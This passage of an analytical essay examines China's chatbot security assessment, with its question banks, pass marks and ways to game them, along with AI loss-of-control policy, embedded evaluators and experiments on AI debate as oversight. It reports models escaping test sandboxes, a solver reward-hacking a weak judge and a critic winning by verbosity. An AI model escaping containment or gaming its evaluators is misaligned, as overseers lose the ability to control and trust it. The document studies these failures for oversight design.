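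The procedure is now routine. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 filed services by the end of 2025, more than half of them from that year. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists 48 more for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert later reported another 72 for March and April, bringing the total to 868. Tech Jack Solutions, a vendor, estimates that a filing takes three to six months.

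The company first assesses its service, either itself or through an outside agency, under *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The report must mark each requirement "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with supporting evidence. If the company does the work itself, its legal representative and the people in charge of the safety assessment and its legal part must sign the report. They may have something to lose if officials later get different results.

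Officials then run their own tests. NBC Chicago, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in 2024 that local CAC officials would ask models questions, many about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping, and would also review training data and safety processes. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that a special CAC team "sat in our conference room to do the audit" (quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*).

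### Three question banks

The current tests come from GB/T 45654, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated it. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps most of the 2024 document's numbers. The "T" marks it as recommended, not mandatory, but its drafters wrote it to support filing.

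The assessment covers 31 risks in five categories. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion of state power, promoting terrorism and spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as defamation or invasion of privacy. The remaining two, seriously inaccurate answers and unhelpful ones, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

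The company builds a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which it updates weekly, and three banks of test questions, which it updates monthly. It also checks its training data.

| What the company tests | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks, in each check |
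| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data | None set | 4,000 items checked by people and 10% of all data by software | At least 96% acceptable for people, 98% for software |

Press reports tend to run these numbers together. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, mentions a 2,000-question exam and a 95 per cent refusal rate in the same sentence, so a reader could take them for one test. The pass mark for the 2,000 questions is 90 per cent acceptable answers, rather than refusals. The 95 per cent refusal rate applies to the separate bank of 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse. The *Financial Times* reported that models should not reject more than 5 per cent of the questions put to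 them, but that limit applies only to questions the chatbot should answer.

The regulator may ask for much more than these minimums. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report from July 2024 that companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. The written minimums were the same then, at 2,000 and 500.

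### One chatbot's assessment

Suppose a company has collected 10 million pieces of text to train a chatbot. It has already dropped one web forum because 7 per cent of a sample from it was illegal or "unhealthy", above the 5 per cent limit for any source. Its staff read 4,000 of the remaining items and accept 97 per cent, and its software scans a million and accepts 98.5 per cent, so the training data pass.

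The company then asks the chatbot 1,000 general questions, and its staff find something prohibited in 80 answers. The software checks the answers to another 1,000 questions and flags 90. The scores are 92 and 91 per cent, so the chatbot passes this part too.

The chatbot does worse on the questions it should refuse. It refuses 279 of the 300, or 93 per cent, but needs to refuse 285. The company installs a stricter filter, which raises the figure to 291. But the chatbot then also refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer, and the limit is 15. Many of these are about Chinese history and the political system, which a chatbot should be able to discuss under the standard. The company trains it to give officially acceptable answers to them, and the number of wrongly refused questions falls to 12. The chatbot still refuses 288 of the questions it should refuse, so it passes every part of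 the assessment.

A chatbot that refused every question would get full marks on the questions it should refuse, and also on the general questions, because a refusal contains nothing prohibited. It would fail only the limit on refusals.

The sample is small enough that a chatbot can pass by luck. One that would refuse 93 per cent of such questions on average has about a 10 per cent chance of passing by refusing at least 285 in a sample of 300. If the company drew five separate samples and reported the best, that chance would rise to about 40 per cent. Officials can prevent such selective reporting by choosing the questions themselves.

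The pass marks also apply to average scores across many risks. In a bank of the minimum size, 50 of the 2,000 general questions might concern terrorism, as might 20 of the 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse. A chatbot that wrote terrorist propaganda whenever somebody asked, but was otherwise perfect, would score about 97.5 per cent on the general questions and 96 per cent on the refusals, and would usually pass both tests. An official who saw the propaganda would surely object, but he wouldn't learn of it from the scores alone.

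### What officials can judge for themselves

A CAC official doesn't need to understand machine learning to judge political content. The party decides what counts as undermining national unity, so the official can read an answer and tell whether it is acceptable. The assessment meets the four conditions fairly well for political content. The pass marks are set in advance, and the official can read the answers and sees them before release. The company writes the first set of questions and marks its own answers, but the official can ask other questions.

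For many other requirements, the assessor only reviews documents. GB/T 45654 requires companies to make answers more accurate, but the assessor checks the technical plans for measures to do this and doesn't test whether the answers are true. Companies must also regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. This requirement is the closest the standard comes to alignment. The assessor checks that the company has an inspection method and records of using it, but nobody plants a backdoor to test whether the method would detect it, as they would in a planted-flaw audit.

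None of the 31 risks explicitly covers deception by the model itself, biological weapons or malware. A question writer could include some requests for dangerous help under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws", but could also write the required numbers of questions without including any such requests.

The 2024 document had a clause on long-term risks. Companies were to pay close attention to these risks, be cautious about AI that might deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself, and watch for the use of AI in making malware, biological weapons or chemical weapons. But this clause is in chapter 4 and the assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so a company could get a perfect report without acting on it. The 2025 standard has no clause on deception or self-replication. The drafters may have thought these risks belonged in other documents, since by then China had a separate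 safety framework that discussed them.

The drafters removed fixed numbers from at least one rule. In 2024, a company had to take measures such as suspending a user who entered prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets the company set its own limits, as long as it announces the rule to users.

### Do companies neglect what the test leaves out?

The agencies in TelecomLive's summary train chatbots to meet the censorship requirements. The *Financial Times* also spoke in 2024 to staff at groups that help companies through the process. Such preparation isn't necessarily bad, just as driving lessons can make someone a better driver as well as help them pass the test. Its value depends on how closely the test resembles what the chatbot will face in use.

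The standard encourages companies to train for the test. It suggests they write questions likely to provoke dangerous answers, use them to improve the model, and then test it again. It doesn't require them to keep these questions separate from the assessment questions. If a company uses the same questions for both, its score may mostly show that the model has learned them.

Officials who bring their own questions can detect this if the company doesn't know what they will ask, which may be one reason for their secrecy. The employee in Hangzhou said that the company failed at first, that "the reason wasn't very clear", and that it had to talk to its peers and guess what to change. It passed the second time, after months. Secrecy that makes answers harder to memorise also makes the fault harder to fix, and a company that has to guess will probably avoid risk on every subject that might have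 caused the failure. This account comes from one anonymous person and predates the 2025 standard.

Chinese chatbots seem to follow the official line outside the security assessment too. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three of them, using accounts set to New York and questions in simplified Chinese. All three kept to the government's position on China's political system and territorial claims. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* finds that DeepSeek's model has increasingly answered politically sensitive questions with template responses that resemble the wording of state media.

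The limit on refusals may have contributed to this. A company can't let its chatbot refuse every sensitive question, but it can train the chatbot to give an approved reply. The chatbot could still refuse every question about Xi if he came up in only 10 of the 300 questions it should answer, since it is allowed to refuse 15. But these tests can't show that the security assessment caused the behaviour, because Chinese companies also have to obey other censorship rules and their models learn partly from a censored internet.

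There is less evidence about dangers that the assessment doesn't measure. The best recent example involves Moonshot, one of the companies the CAC reviewed in 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 model got around the restrictions of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, at the UK AI Security Institute. Question banks about prohibited content would probably not have predicted this, so the incident shows a gap in the assessment. It doesn't show that the assessment made Moonshot careless, because OpenAI's agents had escaped their own test environment in July, and OpenAI doesn't prepare its models for Chinese censors.

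Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of workers with several tasks would predict that companies move effort towards the questions that decide whether they can launch. We can't confirm this without knowing how many people Chinese companies assigned to different kinds of safety work before and after filing began, and those figures don't seem to be public. Competition could also weaken the effect. In the introduction to its translation, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter requirements are when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

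The assessment's drafters wanted to control what public services tell people, so it would be unfair to call it a failed test of alignment. Its design is sensible for that purpose. The limit on refusals blocks the easiest way to cheat, which is to refuse to answer. AI agents found the same trick in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's jailbreak experiment. Other governments also rely on tests that produce a number, such as the UK AI Security Institute's attack simulations.

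The companies under assessment also helped write the standard. Its drafting organisations include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The state probably needed the companies' expertise, but they had an interest in writing tests they could pass.

### How China is approaching loss of control

A separate series of Chinese official documents discusses the danger of losing control of AI. The first AI safety framework, published under the CAC's guidance in September 2024, said that future AI might obtain resources on its own, replicate itself and seek power. The Straits Times reports that the second version, a year later, described a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence and added the principle of "preventing loss of control".

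The standards committee released the third version on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Research institutes and companies again helped draft it. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and raises the possibility that AI could develop beyond people's ability to foresee and control it. The framework includes appendices on grading risks and on managing the risks of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

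In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies issued a policy on agents that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. It requires developers to get better at detecting improper behaviour, stopping it and recovering from it. They must also distinguish decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those the agent may make alone (Báo Mới, *Trung Quốc chuẩn bị cho kịch bản AI*). In June China announced its first national standard for connecting agents, which would give them digital identities. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* that the standard aims to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents.

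China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, believes it would be the first in the world, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems.

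A research centre led by the industry ministry is building a new safety benchmark. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that it will score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and will include automated stress tests. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654. If the list is the same too, the centre may test the old risks more thoroughly without adding loss of control, even though it will score value alignment.

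On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls with more specific criteria. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the controls would ban exports of AI with high success rates at escaping sandboxes, replicating itself or carrying out cyberattacks. Companies would need a licence to export a frontier model if it had at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 operations to train, or ranked in the top ten of a leaderboard.

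An official could apply some of these measures more easily than others:

| Measure | What an official could test |
|---|---|
| Principle of preventing loss of control | Nothing until somebody turns it into a task with a pass mark |
| May 2026 policy on agents | Whether a person can stop an agent, and whether it asks permission when it should |
| Digital identities for agents | Whether an agent has a valid identity, though not what it will do |
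| Mandatory standard for agents | Nothing yet, because the drafters haven't finished |
| Benchmark reported in July 2026 | Scores on 31 risks, once the centre has built it |
| Proposed export controls | Size and leaderboard rank from records; sandbox escape only with specialists |

The policy on agents seems the easiest of the loss-of-control measures to turn into a test. An official could adapt the paired question banks from the chatbot assessment by giving an agent 300 tasks that need the user's permission and 300 that don't, then counting how often it asks. This would catch both an agent that ignores its limits and one that asks about everything. The official could also order the agent to stop halfway through a task and time how long it takes to stop.

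However, he would need a much stricter pass mark. If an agent faces 1,000 decisions a day that need permission and asks for it 95 per cent of the time, it will act without permission 50 times a day. A chatbot's bad answer may do no harm if the reader ignores it, but an agent might already have moved money or deleted files. An agent might also behave better during a drill if it recognised that it was being tested. Xi said in July that AI should "always remain under human control", but a sample of 300 tasks cannot establish that an agent always will.

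The proposed export controls come closest to testing for dangerous abilities such as self-replication, but they would restrict only what leaves China. A model too dangerous to export could still be used inside China, where its filing would depend mainly on how it answered questions.

China's five-year plan to 2030 calls for wider AI legislation and specific rules for agents, and sets a target of raising adoption of agents and new intelligent devices from 40 per cent in 2025 to more than 90 per cent. Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* notes that the plan doesn't explain how to calculate this figure. An official judged by it would have a clear reason to approve more agents, but there is no comparable score yet for whether people can control them.

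## Can a ruler rely on other people, or on AI systems, to do the checking?

A ruler who can't judge alignment research can ask someone else to judge it. Juan Perón couldn't follow nuclear physics, but he cancelled his fusion project after several groups of physicists had examined it and agreed that it didn't work. He needed physicists who were competent, honest and free to give an unwelcome answer, and he had to choose them without being a physicist himself.

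Relying on other people to do the checking creates a regress. Suppose a minister appoints a panel to review a developer's safety report. He doesn't know whether the panel is any good, so he appoints a second panel to review the first. He has the same doubt about the second panel, and a third would only give him another expert opinion he can't check.

The regress stops if the ruler can check something himself. In a planted-flaw audit, he can test the panel's competence by comparing its answers with the list in his safe. The panel's honesty is harder to test, because auditors who find every planted flaw may still keep quiet about a real one if they would lose their jobs for reporting it. To judge their honesty, he has to ask who pays them, who can dismiss them and what they would gain by exposing a mistake.

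### Rival teams, expert panels and foreign reviewers

A ruler can fund two teams and reward each for finding errors in the other's work. But if he can't tell real errors from invented ones, the teams will report many of both. Soviet engine designers readily criticised each other, and each stood to gain if the other lost his funding. Rivalry works better when the critic has to produce something a layman can see, such as an input that makes the other team's program crash. It fails when both teams have the same thing to lose. Two laboratories funded from the same alignment budget may both avoid saying that the whole approach is hopeless.

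In August 2025 two competing developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, published tests of each other's models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic found worrying behaviour in two OpenAI models, especially when users tried to misuse them, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's models did less well on some jailbreak tests. Neither company needed the other's approval, which makes the criticism more believable. But they tested models that were already public, and both said that their newer ones had improved, so the criticism probably did little harm to either company.

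Experts on a domestic panel have less reason to invent faults, but they may overlook real ones if the ruler controls their careers. Suppose half of all systems are unsafe, and an honest panel approves every safe system and 20 per cent of the unsafe ones. A system it approves has a 17 per cent chance of being unsafe. If half of all panels are so afraid of the ruler that they approve everything, panels on average approve 60 per cent of unsafe systems, and the chance that an approved system is unsafe rises to about 38 per cent. A second panel adds little if it has the same fear. The ruler can still believe a rejection, since only an honest panel would give one.

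Foreign reviewers don't owe their careers to the ruler, but they need access to what they are checking. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, an American model. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute couldn't properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

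Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, partly solve this problem. Foreigners can test them without permission, although they can't see how the developer trained them. But the ruler has to believe their findings. Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes a *China Daily* editorial that dismissed American executives' calls to slow AI development as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. A government that thinks this way may discount a foreign warning even when it is correct, and foreign reviewers may in fact have loyalties of their own.

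### Evaluators inside the developer

An outside tester usually sees a finished model, but an evaluator who works inside the company can also watch the training, read internal reports and talk to staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving such evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same.

Six people from METR had started at Anthropic by 15 October, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as the staff who assess the models' risks. They can't see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, usually, the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require METR to black out passages in a few narrow categories fixed beforehand.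 METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company, because banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

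Financial ties are another difficulty. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have no financial dependence on the company. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a company it pays and already ran a joint business group with. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has since described a separate three-level scheme for partners including Accenture.

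OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training gave models a reason to subvert their safeguards and whether OpenAI would detect an attempt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

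Embedded evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they say.

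An outside reviewer can still disagree in public with the company that invited it. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and development and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected, among other things, to Anthropic's use of a small staff survey as evidence. A minister can see such a disagreement without understanding the survey, but he can't as easily see what the two sides settled beforehand. In an earlier review, METR (2025) noted that both Anthropic's report and its own assessment had gone through several revisions as the two organizations exchanged comments.

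On 29 September executives of six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord, promising to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The evaluators at Anthropic can publish criticism, but they work there because the company lets them. An audit law, such as the one in Illinois, makes inspection a legal duty, though somebody still has to decide which auditors are competent and independent. Channel NewsAsia describes China's system as a combination of duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. China has not proposed embedding independent monitors. Its officials can demand an inspection, but they answer to the same state that wants AI adopted quickly.

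Giving evaluators better access and more independence won't make the tests themselves more informative. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results show much about a model beyond the specific settings in which people tested it.

### How a debate between AI systems works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way for a weak judge to use AI systems that know more than he does. The third author is the same Amodei who now runs Anthropic. The simplest version has five steps:

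1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, in which each can attack a weak step in the other's argument.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system told him the most useful true thing.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning.

The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. Suppose one system, Alice, claims there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000. The right answer is 168, and Alice has wrongly included 91. Her opponent, Bob, says she is wrong. Alice must now split her total, and she claims 96 primes below 500 and 73 above. Bob disputes the first figure, so she splits that too. After about ten rounds, they disagree about a single number. Alice says 91 is prime, Bob replies that it is 7 times 13, and the judge only has to check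 that multiplication on a pocket calculator.

Irving and colleagues describe a similar dispute over a proof thousands of pages long. One system names the first faulty step, the other defends it, and they continue until they disagree about one inference simple enough for the judge to check. A judge who can only make quick checks can confirm an answer to any problem in the complexity class NP, where every correct answer has a short proof. If he watches a perfectly played debate, he can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is thought to be much larger and includes finding the best move in many board games. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real AI systems don't play perfectly and real judges aren't algorithms.

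This can also end the regress. A judge who can't evaluate an answer might understand a flaw that somebody points out. If he can't tell whether the flaw is real, he can hear a rebuttal, and so on until he reaches a point he can settle without having to decide which system is more honest.

The central assumption is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The two systems also have to be about equally strong, or the stronger one might tell lies the weaker one can't expose. Each must prioritize winning over helping the other. And the judge has to rule fairly on the last point, even if the true answer contradicts his existing beliefs.

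Safety assessments may be harder to split into parts than a count of prime numbers. Irving and colleagues note that the method works well when the judge can combine separate considerations by something as simple as addition, but they aren't sure it works in general. An expert may think a system unsafe because of ten weak signs, none convincing alone. If Bob wins the argument over the weakest sign, the judge may wrongly dismiss the other nine.

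### Debates before human judges

The first experiment used an AI judge and handwritten digits. Two programs could see the whole digit, and one argued for the right answer while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge saw only six pixels, which the programs chose. It was right 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent when it saw six random pixels. The program arguing for a wrong digit had to name it at the start. When it was allowed to change its answer, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4 per cent.

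People judging real questions are harder to help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers about scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most of them, such as supersonic aircraft. The volunteers chose the right one of two statements 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and 57.6 per cent of the time afterwards. The debates improved their judgment, but only to 7.6 percentage points above chance.

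A single AI adviser didn't help, and judges' accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to single advisers because the adviser had to defend the false statement in half of the cases, so a judge who always believed the adviser would have scored 50 per cent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that earlier experiments favouring debate over a single adviser had the same design. A minister's real adviser may be right much more than half the time, though the minister wouldn't know it.

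Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent by combining several human judges' votes and giving more weight to the confident ones. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not help. A ruler could therefore do better by polling several laymen privately than by putting them in a committee, but he would still be wrong about a third of the time.

A skilled debater can also exploit the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study included only debates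 in which the trick had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may matter less. But these debaters had not been trained on thousands of verdicts, which might have made them more persuasive.

### Debates before weaker AI judges

No ruler has time to judge every answer an AI system gives, so developers would have to let a weaker, better understood AI do most of the judging. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers.

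In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic claimed. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but ministers might reasonably ask whether a human adviser is better than they are at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether they check what the adviser claims. A single criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

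Google DeepMind tested the effects of training a model to win such debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had a model solve mathematics problems for a weaker judge that rewarded answers it thought correct. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 without one, and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded it using the correct answers.

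At first, however, the critic learned to beat the judge almost every time by writing at great length, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words. They could see the problem because they had the right answers, which nobody will have for an open question about safety.

Debate can also make judges less accurate. When Carro and colleagues used AI judges, debate lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, though it raised GPT-5.2's from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent.

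### When every adviser is a copy of one model

Irving and colleagues suggested using the same model on both sides of a debate, so that neither side would be stronger. Kenton and colleagues did this, and their critic still caught many of the solver's errors because training rewarded it for doing so. A copy can expose a lie or a careless slip, but it's much less likely to expose a mistake it would have made itself. If neither side disputes a false statement, nobody tells the judge it's wrong. Copies might also share a hidden aim that matters more to them than winning the debate.

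If a ruler adds more copies of the same model as judges, their evidence is correlated. Carro and colleagues set up panels of seven judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and told some to begin with a true belief and others with a false one. During discussion, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time but a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels drawn from five different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent, so discussion favoured correct answers. The mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the variety of models may not explain all of the improvement.

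Buying advice from several companies may not be enough, because different models can make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. A ruler could test his own advisers without knowing how they work, by giving them questions with known answers and counting how often they get the same ones wrong.

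### Does an autocrat have an advantage?

An autocrat can solve some of these problems by decree. He can order every developer to admit inspectors, hand over training records and let rival teams examine the same model. He can pay for several teams even if no investor would. He can also stop a project without worrying that a domestic competitor will finish it first. American companies lack that assurance, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how this makes it hard for any of them to slow down alone. In 2023, China showed that it can hold all its companies back at once, when they delayed chatbot launches for months while the regulator finished its rules.

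A ruler still has foreign competitors and may fear them more than a company fears its rivals. An order to stop also helps only if he gives it at the right time, which depends on someone telling him that something is wrong. If he punishes people who bring bad news, his inspectors may report very little of what they see. Stalin could have ordered a fair trial of Lysenko's methods but never did, and his subordinates had good reason not to suggest one.

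A democracy has roughly the opposite problem. Its government may know little about what happens inside a company, and the company may silence its own staff. But the two former OpenAI employees could complain publicly, and METR could call Anthropic's report inadequate without fearing arrest. A legislature can pass a law to get better access, but an autocrat can't make his experts feel safe that way, because they know he can ignore the law. He may be able to earn their trust by spending years rewarding people who report failures, but he would lose it with a single arrest.

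The people who train a ruler's AI advisers fear prison, just as his human advisers do, so they may train the systems to give answers that he likes. He could buy a model trained abroad, but then he would have to decide whether to trust the foreigners who trained it.
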